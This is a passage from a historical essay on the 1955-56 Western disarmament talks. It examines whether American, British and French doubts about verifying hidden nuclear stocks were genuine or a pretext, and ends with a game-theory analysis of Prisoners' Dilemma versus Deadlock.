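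In the same letter, Lodge wrote that Eisenhower's proposal had won the United States a position of "unprecedented advantage". He wanted the delegation to "worry" it "like a dog with a bone" instead, and not let the allies "wriggle away" or the Russians "change the subject". He complained that the British and French tended to take Soviet schemes at face value. He also expected world opinion to make Moscow accept aerial inspection eventually, so he was pressing a proposal he thought could succeed. Setting the earlier positions aside would have helped keep the talks on Open Skies, though Lodge did not make that connection himself.

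On 25 August Stassen explained the reservation to the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Sergei Striganov. The earlier positions would be inactive "pending further study and understanding of the role of inspection and of its capabilities", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1955). He also mentioned "the changing technological situation". In March the American delegation had named a specific problem, accounting for past production. Stassen's wording in August could cover that problem, but also missiles, hydrogen bombs or almost anything else.

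Stassen also said that Washington was considering having panels of technical experts visit selected sites in each country and try out methods of inspection. This interested the Soviet diplomats more than the reservation did. Striganov and his colleague asked two or three times whether the teams would be mixed or national and when the United States would propose them, while the memorandum records no question from them about the reservation. The offer of practical tests counts somewhat in Stassen's favour, because the tests could have shown that inspection worked better than Washington expected.

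The reservation covered more than nuclear weapons. In December Lodge listed its main subjects as reductions in conventional arms, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, reductions in their number, and the stages of a disarmament plan. The accounting gap was a strong reason to reconsider prohibition and a weaker one to reconsider partial nuclear reductions, but it had no direct bearing on conventional arms.

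Washington had linked troop cuts to atomic disarmament, but it was already loosening that link. In December, Stassen told Dulles that the General Assembly resolution the United States had just co-sponsored meant conventional reductions need not wait for atomic ones. If so, doubts about atomic stocks were no longer a good reason to keep the troop ceilings suspended.

In public, the Western delegations presented the change on nuclear weapons as a delay. According to the United Nations, a delegate defending their draft told the Assembly's First Committee that nuclear weapons could not be totally eliminated until scientists had found better methods of detection and governments had agreed on adequate inspection. The delegate said a treaty could provide for elimination once governments could control it effectively. In private, Stassen had assumed since May that it would never be possible to verify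 total nuclear disarmament. Lodge noticed that Stassen had not said in his latest report whether the United States favoured prohibition "even as an ultimate objective", and asked for a definite policy.

Lodge also asked Stassen to get authority to lift the reservation, which he called clumsy in parliamentary terms and very damaging in the Cold War. He wanted the government to stop announcing that it had suspended its policies, rather than return to its earlier positions, and added that "we can get the same results" without the reservation. He did think the government should now consider some real disarmament, such as a freeze or small regional cuts. He reported that Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, seemed impressed by the American willingness to begin with limited measures, and suggested that Stassen build on this.

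### An inspection force for surprise attack

Washington's inspection studies that autumn dealt mostly with surprise attack. If it had reserved its positions mainly because of missing bomb material, the studies should have concentrated on finding or measuring that material.

The Joint Chiefs submitted their plan on 19 October. They wanted to begin with a trial in which each side named one bomber base, one submarine base, one army division and a few similar units, and the other side's inspectors checked the information on the ground and from the air. Later stages would extend this to all major forces, but ground inspectors would see nuclear storage sites only from the outside. The Joint Chiefs also excluded factories and other installations associated with nuclear weapons from the opening stages, which would cover most other kinds of installation. The full system would need 35,738 military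 personnel on the ground, plus four Air Force wings and four Navy squadrons.

These limits protected American secrets as well as Soviet ones. Inspectors could have watched bombs leave a storage site but could not have counted those inside. The Joint Chiefs soon worried that their own figure was excessive and told their staff to reduce it.

Stassen finished his own version on 1 November. It called for observers at 280 posts inside the Soviet Union, aerial surveillance from four bases outside it, and 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, at a cost of $600 million to $700 million a year. He claimed only that this would serve "certain limited but very important objectives", such as tracking forces that could carry out an atomic attack. Besides Open Skies and modest troop cuts, he wanted to devote all future nuclear production to peaceful purposes. As Condit describes them, neither his plan nor the Joint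 Chiefs' plan provided for reconstructing past nuclear production.

That was reasonable if the aim was a freeze. But it meant the studies could not show whether inspectors could account for old material well enough to make the Anglo-French plan safe. Stassen had already assumed that inspectors could not, and further study of airfields and railway junctions would not have changed his mind.

The size of the inspection force embarrassed Lodge, Stassen and Eisenhower. Lodge had told other delegations that ground observers would supplement Eisenhower's plan, but he had not expected anything like 20,000 of them. Some delegations had supported the combination because they thought it would be less intrusive than earlier inspection schemes. On 22 December Stassen himself told the Council that he no longer considered the system desirable. He said the inspectors would be virtual hostages and doubted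 that the Soviet Union would admit so many. The number surprised Eisenhower, who doubted that the United States could seriously propose it. At Geneva he had told Khrushchev that the much simpler Soviet system of posts was impractical because it needed too many inspectors.

### Dinner with Dulles

On 30 December Stassen dined alone with Dulles, who recorded the conversation in a note the next day. Stassen said his group had become convinced that "any substantial disarmament would not really be in the interest of the United States". He said the best goal was to stabilise armaments near their present level, and that going lower would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could reverse the cuts more quickly.

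In *Memorandum of a Conversation*, Dulles (1955) recorded replying that if this was really the American position, the government needed to consider carefully how to explain it in public. He said it could not keep "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" and finding "various excuses" for delay.

This is very strong evidence for the charge of pretext. The Secretary of State was speaking privately to Stassen, who was in charge of disarmament policy, and chose to write the words down. But he did not say which excuses he meant, and he presented his remark as a consequence of Stassen's view. The accounting problem may have been one of those excuses. If so, the government was using a true statement as an excuse, and proving the statement true does not settle the dispute.

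In his explanation, Stassen argued that the Soviet Union could rearm faster, not that inspectors would fail to detect its rearmament. His argument could be true even if the inspectors saw all of the rearmament.

### The Council meeting of 26 January 1956

Less than four weeks later, Stassen took a revised plan to the Council. According to *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a historical account of that year's negotiations, he presented it as a compromise, but Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they saw no compromise in it. The plan again called for a large inspection force, now 30,000 to 40,000 people, which Stassen justified by the size of the Soviet bloc. He told the Council that he opposed half measures in inspection.

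In the first year that aerial inspection operated, American forces might fall from 2.8 million to 2.5 million men if the Soviets made a similar cut, and the defence budget might fall by 5 percent. After perhaps two years, if the Soviet Union had also accepted external inspection of its nuclear plants, both sides would use all newly produced nuclear material for peaceful purposes. They would announce troop movements in advance, and the United States could take countermeasures if Moscow broke the agreement.

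Stassen then listed what the United States would not agree to, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956):

- the elimination of existing nuclear weapons
- an end to nuclear tests
- drastic reductions in forces or armaments for about five years
- any agreement that inspectors could not effectively verify
- any agreement at all unless the Soviet bloc opened itself up

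Only the last two items are about inspection. In May, Stassen had based his refusal to eliminate nuclear weapons on the limits of inspection, but the refusals to end tests and to cut forces deeply had other sources. In November he had been willing to end tests as part of a comprehensive agreement. The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission objected, and by January he had added ending tests to the list of things to refuse.

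He also attached conditions to the Council's approval. One was that if the Soviets accepted the American position, the United States should have "one more chance to take a hard look" before carrying it out. Noel-Baker accused Western governments of abandoning a proposal when Moscow accepted it, and this American official asked in advance for the right to do so. The request does not prove bad faith, because governments often reserve a final decision until they have seen the text of a treaty. But Moscow would have had reason to doubt that accepting the American position would lead to an agreement.

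Dulles, by contrast, objected that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on the scale the plan required, especially when the United States was offering hardly any disarmament in return. World opinion would doubt that the offer was sincere, he said, because it left out what most people considered the central problem. He also thought Stassen had chosen the hardest subject, ground forces, which a dictatorship could expand quickly and quietly.

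In proposing an alternative, Dulles conceded that inspectors could not verify how many nuclear weapons the Soviets might have hidden, but asked whether they could control the bombers and missiles that would deliver them. He suggested that as few as a thousand inspectors in the Soviet Union might be enough to prevent a surprise attack. He complained that the Council had never received an adequate study of a smaller inspection system or of deeper arms reductions. He fully accepted the technical doubt and did not think it ruled out a substantial agreement, though he left the final judgment to the military.

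Stassen replied that no agreement would add to American security unless it made surprise attack impossible, and that a smaller inspection force would only give a false impression of safety. He believed that a sincere Soviet government would accept the larger one. But Wilson, speaking for the Defense Department, thought far fewer inspectors might be enough if they could move freely. He thought it mattered more what the United States would do after a violation. He compared the Soviets to the union leaders he had faced as head of General Motors, whom he had treated as honourable men while being careful about what he agreed to.

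George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, cared more about the balance of power. He said that nuclear capability was America's "one great advantage" and that the country could not limit it while the Soviets kept unlimited conventional forces, because their armies would overrun Western Europe. Eisenhower answered that nuclear weapons could stop such an invasion, but only by killing millions. Dulles said that Humphrey might be right, but that American industry could still decide a war if the country was safe from destruction. Like Eisenhower a year earlier, Dulles saw some advantage in a world without nuclear weapons.

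Radford said that the Joint Chiefs were dealing with people who had no intention of keeping an agreement if they could profit by breaking it. He also feared that once the United States had proposed disarmament, its allies would press it so hard that it could no longer withdraw, even from an arrangement that was clearly harming it. He cited the Korean armistice, saying that the allies made Washington observe the terms while the Communists broke them.

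Late in the meeting Dulles said he was inclined to agree with the Joint Chiefs that a genuine agreement with the Soviets was unlikely. He thought the proposals were therefore "probably an operation in public relations", and that the United States would be isolated if it did not appear to be striving for disarmament. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would be a proposal "that we are genuinely prepared to see carried out".

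Eisenhower was somewhere between them. He said he could have written the Joint Chiefs' objections himself, but thought they were looking too far ahead. In his view, the United States was piling up weapons it knew would never make it safe, and it had to find something that would work. He hoped that a modest proposal made "with a frank purpose" would create enough confidence to go further later. Yet he refused to give Stassen's plan even conditional approval. He asked instead for a draft speech, so the Council could judge how the world might react, and warned against committing the government too deeply in public. Eight months after Stassen's first report, Washington still had no new disarmament policy.

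### Who held which reasons

Most of these officials had several reasons. The table lists the people who stated each reason most clearly between May 1955 and January 1956.

| Reason | Who gave it | What it counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could not find every hidden nuclear weapon | Stassen, Eisenhower, Dulles | Abolishing nuclear weapons |
| The Soviet Union would cheat, or could rearm faster | Joint Chiefs, Wilson, Dulles, Stassen | Large troop cuts and, for the Joint Chiefs, almost any agreement |
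| The nuclear lead offset the Soviet army | Humphrey, and Stassen in part | Nuclear limits without limits on Soviet troops |
| The United States had to keep its allies and overseas bases | Dulles, Eisenhower, Lodge | Openly refusing to negotiate |

Alliance politics mostly pushed Washington towards making an offer. This pressure best explains why the government kept proposing disarmament when so many of its members expected nothing to come of it. Radford saw the same pressure as a reason against making offers, since he thought allies would hold the United States to whatever it proposed.

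Washington had several reasons for refusing to abolish nuclear weapons, and more than one would have been enough by itself. Stassen and Eisenhower rejected abolition because they thought nobody could verify it. Humphrey would have rejected it even with perfect inspection, at least while the Soviet army remained large. The Joint Chiefs would not have trusted the Soviet Union as a treaty partner. Eisenhower is the one for whom the doubt about verification may have been decisive, because he had said in February 1955 that he would accept abolition if someone could show him a foolproof system.

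The accounting gap explains much less about why the government failed to adopt a freeze. Stassen had designed one largely because old stocks were impossible to verify, and Eisenhower and Dulles were willing to explore it in June. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs, who distrusted the Soviet government, resisted it. The decision then had to wait for an inspection system, which grew so large that even its author could not defend it in December. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from the declassified papers that Washington did not favour an agreement at the time, and the January list supports this conclusion at least for the treaty of May 1955.

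The timing of the reservation remains the hardest part to explain. The accounting problem was no worse in September than the Americans had said it was in March. By then, however, Stassen had advised dropping abolition, Eisenhower had a proposal he liked better, and Moscow had accepted much of the old one. No official in these discussions said that Soviet acceptance was the reason for the reservation. But Radford's fear of being held to an offer suggests why that acceptance would have mattered, since after 10 May America's allies might have expected the United States to carry out the Anglo-French plan.

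## What Britain and France doubted and wanted

Britain and France had written most of the proposals Moscow accepted, so they were well placed to press Washington to keep to them, but they did not try very hard. In November 1955 Harold Macmillan told the Commons that Britain still stood by the Anglo-French plan. Six weeks later Nutting said that Britain could not go on to nuclear disarmament until scientists had found a way to control it.

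### Why London made the proposal

Alarm about the hydrogen bomb was one reason. On 5 April 1954, after a series of tests had shown the weapon's range, Clement Attlee, then Leader of the Opposition, called it "a grave threat to civilisation". According to Hansard (1954), he asked the House to welcome an immediate British initiative for talks between the American, Soviet and British leaders, and the House agreed unanimously. The Foreign Office had already drafted a note on disarmament on 1 April, so Parliament did not start the initiative, but its resolution made the initiative harder for ministers to drop. That December an Opposition speaker, quoted in Hansard (1954), complained that the government had treated the resolution "with contempt". The speaker also credited Selwyn Lloyd and Jules Moch with drawing up the Anglo-French plan.

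Churchill, who was Prime Minister until April 1955, wanted to talk to the Soviet leaders. In July 1954 he privately asked Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet Foreign Minister, about a friendly meeting with no agenda, and he was prepared to go without the Americans. He told the Commons in mid-March 1955 that he had given up the idea when Moscow publicly proposed a formal conference on European security (Hansard). His approach to Molotov shows that he hoped to reduce tension, but it is little evidence of whether he expected a disarmament treaty.

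British officials seem to have expected less from disarmament. By early November 1954 London had suggested to the State Department, on Eden's behalf, that the West could offer Moscow a moratorium on nuclear tests, arguing that Moscow would refuse and the West would gain a propaganda advantage. Dulles decided against the offer. In February 1955 the Foreign Office was treating its next concessions in the Sub-Committee as a test of Soviet sincerity. It had some reason to expect another refusal. Even Noel-Baker, according to Hansard, later said that the Soviet Union had been guilty of "obstruction and sabotage" for the ten years up to 1955.

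A government that is testing the other side's sincerity, rather than bluffing, should be ready to act if the other side passes. Nutting's first public response was consistent with a sincere offer. According to Hansard, he told the House on 13 June that Britain's attitude to the plan was not rigid, and he spoke of a Soviet "change of heart". But Britain then waited for the Western governments to finish studying the Soviet text, and by the time they met the Soviet delegate again, the United States had changed its position.

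### A hydrogen bomb of its own

On 1 March 1955 Churchill asked the Commons to approve a defence policy that included building a British hydrogen bomb. He said that all-round disarmament would be the best defence, but that until inspectors were at work the only sane policy was deterrence. According to Hansard (1955), he wanted Britain to have its own weapons partly because the Americans might not give priority to the Soviet targets that threatened Britain most. He also thought having the bomb would give Britain more influence with its allies. Better inspection would have met his condition for abandoning deterrence, but it would not have given Britain that influence.

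Britain's bomb programme was hard to reconcile with the Anglo-French plan or the 10 May proposal, both of which ended in abolition. Schrafstetter (1999), in *Die dritte Atommacht*, an archival study of British policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, notes that in April 1957 Britain still needed more tests before it could start producing hydrogen bombs. Under either plan, it might have had to give up hydrogen bombs before it had any. A government can sensibly build bombs as insurance while negotiating their abolition, but Britain could also have comfortably offered abolition if it expected Moscow to refuse.

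British ministers already had one verification argument that also protected the programme. In the March debate Attlee asked for a halt to nuclear tests, since other countries could tell when an explosion had taken place. Eden answered that the government had once hoped to use this as a check on weapons development, but that scientists could now do some of the work without an explosion. This may well have been true, but it did not address radiation, which also worried Attlee and another Labour member, Barnett Stross. Eden conceded that experiments without explosions might not have the same effect.

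In July Noel-Baker asked Nutting whether Britain was refusing to suspend tests because it wanted to test a hydrogen bomb. Nutting replied that the Soviet plan did not propose a suspension as an isolated act (Hansard, 1955). He was right about the plan, but his reply did not address what Britain wanted.

The bomb's effect on British policy is clearest in 1957, when Stassen was proposing a production cut-off that would have left Britain with a much smaller stockpile than the United States or the Soviet Union. A Cabinet paper warned that an early cut-off date would "completely disrupt our nuclear defence programme". Britain still backed the proposal, but hoped it would fail. Schrafstetter found that the Foreign Office recommended supporting it because the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept it and the United States might reward Britain with nuclear knowledge and material.

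Britain's standards of verification also changed with its interests. In January 1958 Macmillan, now Prime Minister, told Eisenhower that Britain could accept an end to tests if the Americans shared their nuclear knowledge. That August he asked for small tests to remain legal, arguing that inspectors could not control them adequately. Once he was sure of American help, he became an eager supporter of a test ban, and by February 1959 he was saying that perfect monitoring was impossible and that the West should take the risk. He suggested eight to ten inspections to the Soviet leaders, although an expert conference at Geneva had expected about 100 unexplained events a year that would need on-site inspection.

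This evidence is about tests rather than hidden stocks, and it dates from after the Suez crisis, under a different Prime Minister, so it cannot show what Eden's government thought in 1955. But it does show that a British government could treat the same kind of uncertainty as a serious objection one year and a tolerable risk the next.

The production cut-off also makes it harder to believe that Britain and the United States were using the accounting gap as a shared excuse. The American answer to that gap was Stassen's freeze. A freeze in 1955 would have left Britain without a hydrogen bomb and permanently behind the two larger powers, whereas abolition would at least have left it equal to them. British officials choosing an argument to suit their own weapons programme would have had little reason to choose one that led to a freeze.

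### West Germany first

The British government was less flexible about Germany than about the timing of nuclear disarmament. In the March debate Attlee called for an immediate meeting of the American, Soviet and British leaders. Churchill and Eden insisted that all the countries concerned first ratify the Paris Agreements, which would bring a rearmed West Germany into NATO. Churchill said the Soviet government would agree to meet only if the West postponed ratification again, and that he would never consider another postponement. Attlee, who thought the bomb mattered more than Germany, lost the vote by 298 to 268.

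Churchill cared less about the 12 German divisions, which he called a symbol, than about keeping Germany from falling under Soviet influence. He believed that Moscow had timed its July 1954 conference proposal to dissuade France from ratifying an earlier scheme for a European army, and he called this a "quite reasonable" Soviet aim. A minister who thought this way would naturally look for a motive concerning Germany in any generous Soviet offer. In September 1954, Moscow announced that it accepted the Anglo-French plan as a basis for talks. That same month, Eden brought the allies together in London to settle the terms of German rearmament.

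But by 10 May 1955 West Germany was already in NATO. The need to protect ratification can explain why London delayed a summit in March, but not why it failed to pursue the Soviet offer in the summer. The remaining fear was that the offer would undo West Germany's membership. In mid-July Heinrich von Brentano, the West German Foreign Minister, told a secret meeting of the alliance that the Soviet proposal of 10 May was meant to detach his country from the West and get American troops out of Europe, according to NATO's *Summary Reports of the North Atlantic Council* (1955). He had good grounds, since the proposal called for closing all foreign bases. Yet a month before Brentano spoke, his Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had publicly attached great importance to a world disarmament agreement, even before the powers settled some of their political disputes, as a Labour member pointed out to Nutting.

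France argued much the same at the meeting. Antoine Pinay, the Foreign Minister, said there could be no security in Europe while one side had far larger forces than the other, and that France would insist on keeping the alliance and oppose a neutral Germany. He did not mention fissile material. His first argument was a reason to welcome the force ceilings Moscow had accepted, since they would have removed most of the Soviet advantage in men.

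### What London knew about hidden stocks

British ministers were discussing how hard a nuclear ban would be to enforce before the Americans raised the problem in the Sub-Committee. Lloyd had conceded in June 1954 that enforcement was becoming harder. In his March 1955 speech, ten weeks before the Soviet offer, Churchill illustrated the problem of hidden stocks by pointing to the dispatch box on the table in front of him. He said that less plutonium than would fill the box could give world domination to a great power that alone possessed it, and that plutonium was "quite a safe thing to store".

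The British plausibly reached this view on their own. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear information with them in 1946, so British scientists had built their own bombs and knew from experience how little material a bomb needs. Churchill said he followed the science through his long friendship with Lord Cherwell, a physicist. But neither Lloyd nor Churchill referred to a British study of how accurately inspectors could reconstruct past production, which is a more specific question than whether someone can hide plutonium. The British may have relied on the American warning of March 1955 to answer it.

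Britain and France still made their compromise offer of 19 April a few weeks after that warning, even though Britain, at least, already shared the doubt. They may have thought the remaining risk acceptable in return for a much smaller Soviet army, or assumed that the Soviet Union would say no.

Nutting's statements over the following months show when the doubt became a reason not to go ahead. His statement of 13 June did not mention hidden stocks, although the Soviet admission about secret weapon-making had come five weeks earlier. On 6 July William Warbey asked him to deny press suggestions that the government had revised its policy now that agreement was in sight, and no longer believed nuclear disarmament possible or desirable. Nutting said he had "seen nothing to suggest that" and that the policy was the same as always (Hansard, 1955). Stassen had advised Washington to drop abolition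 six weeks before, but nothing in the British statements that summer indicates that London had dropped it.

By 19 December, after the American reservation, Nutting was describing a "scientific barrier". Warbey asked when the government had discovered it. According to Hansard (1955), Nutting answered that the government had known "for some time" that nobody could be completely sure of finding every weapon, but that on 10 May the Soviet government had said disarmament was impossible without that certainty. This was a loose reading of the Soviet text, which still proposed abolition. His answer also does not explain why he had welcomed the same document in June.

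He had tried to address the barrier by proposing, on 7 October, that scientists from all five countries on the Sub-Committee study how to control nuclear weapons. If the doubt had been an excuse, the proposal would have carried some risk, since Soviet scientists would have taken part and the group might have found that inspectors could do better than Western governments were saying. The risk was small if London was confident of what the study would find. In any case, the Soviet Union voted against a version of the idea at the United Nations, and no government had acted on it by the time Nutting spoke.

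The idea came up again in 1959, when John Profumo, a Foreign Office minister, cited Khrushchev as saying that he knew of no way to detect secret stocks. Noel-Baker, who had himself talked to Khrushchev, replied that Khrushchev had agreed that many effective things could be done about them. He then asked why Nutting's committee of scientists was no longer feasible (Hansard, 1959). The two claims are compatible, because inspectors who cannot find a hidden bomb may still be able to make hiding one harder.

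### How far the allies followed Washington

The American reservation did not formally bind Britain or France. On 7 November, the Labour member Sydney Silverman asked whether the two governments had changed their views since Moscow adopted their proposals, and Macmillan said no. Asked whether Britain still stood by the plan, he said "Oh, yes", but added that inspection was vital and that nobody yet had a solution, according to Hansard (1955). Britain still supported the plan but accepted the main American reason for not carrying it out.

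Dulles had prepared the allies for this at the NATO meeting in July. He told them that control was no longer as simple as when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and asked whether the West was ready to open its own industries to foreign inspectors. Lester Pearson, the Canadian Foreign Minister, said that this interested him and that governments should re-examine their old assumptions about control. Macmillan, who spoke before Pearson, discussed only how the allies should consult each other.

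The French had already given way to Washington once, in November 1954, when Dulles persuaded Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France not to call for a moratorium on nuclear tests in a speech to the General Assembly. Moch's first reaction to the Soviet text is good evidence that he had meant the Anglo-French plan seriously, but Pinay's priorities at the NATO meeting were the alliance and Germany.

Britain and France kept writing their own disarmament proposals, but they wanted American backing for them. In March 1956 Guy Mollet, the new French Prime Minister, announced another joint plan, agreed with Eden, and said he believed the United States would support it, according to the Press Association's *Talks on Arms Control*. Stassen was in London that week for talks with Nutting. In April Lloyd told the Commons that Britain and France had taken several joint initiatives over the past two years,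 beginning with the 1954 plan (Hansard, 1956).

London may also have felt less need for a treaty by then. Swann (1994), in *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956*, writes that the Geneva summit convinced Eden and Macmillan that there would be no major war. By the end of the year the Foreign Office thought Moscow still wanted world supremacy but would now pursue it mainly through trade and aid. A treaty that cut the Soviet army would have done little to counter that strategy.

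Judging by the allied evidence, Britain and France more likely went along with an American change of position than shared a pretext with Washington. If all three had agreed on the change together, Lodge would hardly have worried in August about keeping the allies in line. Britain also stood to lose from the freeze Stassen wanted. London and Washington, at least, did share a technical doubt, which the British had expressed publicly before the Soviet offer. But it had not stopped them from proposing abolition in 1954 or easing the terms in April 1955, so it was not decisive for them then. It became their stated reason for waiting only after Washington had stopped supporting the plan. Britain and France had little incentive to resist the American change, since waiting let Britain continue with its hydrogen bomb and let both governments avoid a quarrel with the ally on whom their defence depended.

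## Whether refusing an unverifiable deal shows a wish for no deal

Noel-Baker judged the Western governments mainly by what they did in public. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, could also read the secret papers, and he too concluded that Washington did not want an agreement in 1955. His article, first published in 1990, uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. But a government that badly wants disarmament may also refuse a treaty if it expects the other side to cheat, so a refusal alone does not show that a government wants no agreement.

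### Prisoners' Dilemma and Deadlock

Scholars often describe an arms race as a Prisoners' Dilemma. Each side would most like to keep its weapons while the other disarms, and would least like the reverse. But both would rather disarm together than both keep arming. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Washington and the second is its value to Moscow. The numbers are invented.

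| Prisoners' Dilemma | Moscow disarms | Moscow arms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington disarms | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Washington arms | 5, −5 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Moscow does, Washington does better by arming. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if Moscow disarms, and 1 instead of −5 if Moscow arms. Moscow faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1, although each would get 3 if both disarmed.

In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the arms race to mutual disarmament. Changing a single number turns the first game into the second:

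| Deadlock | Moscow disarms | Moscow arms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington disarms | 0.5, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Washington arms | 5, −5 | 1, 1 |

Washington now values the arms race at 1 and mutual disarmament at only 0.5. According to E-IR, an international relations website, people generally think that states develop such preferences when they want to remain strong military powers, especially if they have nuclear weapons.

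Inspection helps only in the first game. If inspectors caught any cheating at once and the other side then rearmed, neither side could gain much by cheating. Each would then choose between a payoff of 3 for disarming together and 1 for arming together. In Deadlock, Washington would get 0.5 for disarming together and 1 for arming together, so it would keep its weapons however good the inspectors were.

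In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) advised scholars who see states in conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why the states failed to act on a shared interest. Evangelista, who cites this essay, thought the disarmament talks were a case of Deadlock.

### Evangelista's evidence

Evangelista argues that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, and that the talks failed because the United States did not want a treaty. The first claim is generous to Moscow, which had refused three of the main Western demands on control. The second rests on papers that earlier writers could not read. One was Wilson's memorandum of 28 June 1955 endorsing the Joint Chiefs' objections to Stassen's plan. In 1982 American officials refused to release much of it, including passages that Evangelista quotes, and he obtained the full text only in July 1989.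 Part of what Eisenhower said at the National Security Council on 30 June 1955 was still secret when Evangelista wrote.

Evangelista used the case to criticise two theories of how rivals come to cooperate. One is Tit-for-Tat, in which a side cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. This can work when a Prisoners' Dilemma is repeated, because each side knows that if it cheats today, it will lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. It fails in Deadlock, where one side prefers the arms race and so loses nothing by returning to it. Evangelista also objected that the theory treats each state as a single player and so overlooks domestic pressures for arming. In Washington these came from the armed services and from Strauss, who wanted to protect the uranium industry the government had built up.

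The other theory, known as GRIT, recommends small unilateral concessions to overcome an enemy's mistrust. It assumes that the main obstacle is individual leaders misreading the other side's intentions. Evangelista thought the obstacle lay more in the political coalitions behind a government's bargaining position. If the officials who opposed a treaty understood the Soviet offer and disliked what it would lead to, reassurance from Moscow would not have changed their minds.

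Soviet leaders had critics at home too. Evangelista notes that Soviet supporters of negotiation often had to tell these critics that the country was strong enough to accept an agreement, since admitting weakness would have hurt their case. Some Western analysts believed these statements and concluded that Moscow was confident of its strength, at a time when the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States.

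In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis criticises this line of research for taking preferences as given. Evangelista does try to explain where the American preference came from, but he first has to establish what it was, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. By Condit's account, the Defense Department in June 1955 preferred the existing arms race to any agreement it thought Washington was likely to get. That could mean that the department did not want disarmament, or that it expected every available treaty to be badly verified.

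### Why the refusals look alike

Take a government that values mutual disarmament at 3, the arms race at 1 and being cheated at −5, as Washington does in the Prisoners' Dilemma above. It means to keep any treaty it signs, so it does not count what it could gain by cheating. If p is the chance that the other side cheats and gets away with it, accepting the treaty is worth, on average:

3 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 3 − 8p

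The government should accept only if 3 − 8p is greater than 1, or p is below 0.25. If it estimates p at 0.3, accepting is worth only 0.6, so it refuses.

A Deadlock government that values disarmament at 0.5 also refuses, and would even if p were zero. A historian who first thought the two kinds of government equally likely would still think so after the refusal. If p were 0.1, the first government would accept, because the treaty would be worth 2.2 to it, and only the Deadlock government would refuse. How much a historian can learn from a refusal therefore depends on how likely the government thought the other side was to cheat successfully.

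That estimate, p, is the chance that Moscow would try to hide bombs multiplied by the chance that inspectors would miss them. If Washington put those chances at 60 percent and 50 percent, p would be 0.3. Better inspectors could bring it below 0.25, but so could a more trustworthy Soviet government. Distrust of Moscow and doubt about inspection therefore affect the decision in the same way, and officials who mentioned both together were not necessarily confused.

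The threshold also depends on what the government stands to gain or lose. In general, it should accept if:

p < (value of disarmament − value of arms race) / (value of disarmament − value of being cheated)

If a few hidden bombs would do little harm, so that being cheated is worth −1 instead of −5, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. It also rises to 0.5 if being cheated stays at −5 but the government fears the arms race more and values it at −1. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, without using these numbers, that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm and failing to cooperate does more.

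Two officials could therefore agree about what inspectors could do and still disagree about a treaty. This is roughly what happened in Washington, where the State Department worried more than the Pentagon about an unlimited arms race. A refusal at a p of 0.3 shows that the official finds the arms race tolerable compared with the risk, but not that he would refuse a treaty without the risk.

### Perfect inspection as a test

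The two governments give different answers if inspectors could detect every violation, so the most useful evidence is what each official would have accepted in that case. Few officials considered this directly, but Eisenhower did. In January 1955, Dulles mentioned that the President would accept a foolproof abolition of nuclear weapons, and Wilson wondered whether he still would now that the Soviet Union had a thermonuclear weapon, according to the U.S. Department of State. In February, Eisenhower said he would accept it at once.

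Wilson said in January that if it were possible to eliminate nuclear weapons, a disarmament agreement might not need to do anything else. But he expected any country that could rebuild them to do so as soon as a war began. Inspectors could have reported this rearmament perfectly without preventing it, and the same was true of the faster Soviet rearmament that Stassen later feared. Better accounting for plutonium would not have removed this reason to refuse a deal, though a treaty could have weakened it, for instance by also limiting bombers and missiles.

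The Joint Chiefs, who opposed any disarmament talks with Moscow, come closest to Evangelista's description. In their June 1954 *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (Office of the Historian), they urged the West to press its demands while the United States still had atomic superiority, which they expected the Soviet Union to neutralise between fiscal years 1956 and 1959. A government that plans to use its lead this way has a reason to avoid a treaty that gives up the lead. But that reason lasts only as long as the lead does, so even this would have been a temporary Deadlock.

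Humphrey would not limit nuclear weapons while the Soviet army was unlimited, so he too would have refused a purely nuclear treaty even under perfect inspection. He might have accepted a treaty that cut both nuclear weapons and armies. The answer under perfect inspection therefore depends on the official and the treaty, so no single value in the table can represent "Washington".

### Deals that avoided the barrier

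Officials don't have to act on what they say they would do in a hypothetical world, so their behaviour towards narrower agreements is better evidence. A government held back only by the accounting gap should look for measures that do not depend on old production records, while a Deadlock government, which would not want even a verifiable deal, has no reason to look.

By this test the two departments differed sharply in early 1955. A State Department paper of 7 February suggested considering a limited first step, such as an inspected production cut-off, or a reduction in nuclear weapons without any agreement on armies. A Defense Department paper of 25 January called for a comprehensive plan covering all armaments, with an international organ that, according to the State Department, would own and control all atomic energy material. The organ could not take over all the material without knowing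 how much there was. Three weeks after Loper had told his colleagues that nobody could account fully for past production, his department was proposing a treaty that required such an account. The department may have thought that only a complete system was safe, but insisting on the broadest treaty also kept the inability to account for past production as a barrier to agreement.

Eisenhower took a narrower approach at Geneva. Over lunch on 20 July he told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that either country could hide 500 atomic bombs from any inspector, but that airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories were too large to hide. Zhukov agreed in principle to inspection of these larger targets. Eisenhower was presenting the problem as one both countries shared and suggesting a way around it. However, CNA notes that he did not mention flights over Soviet territory,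 which he proposed the next day, and suspects that he wanted to make Moscow look bad by leading it to reject something it had seemed to favour.

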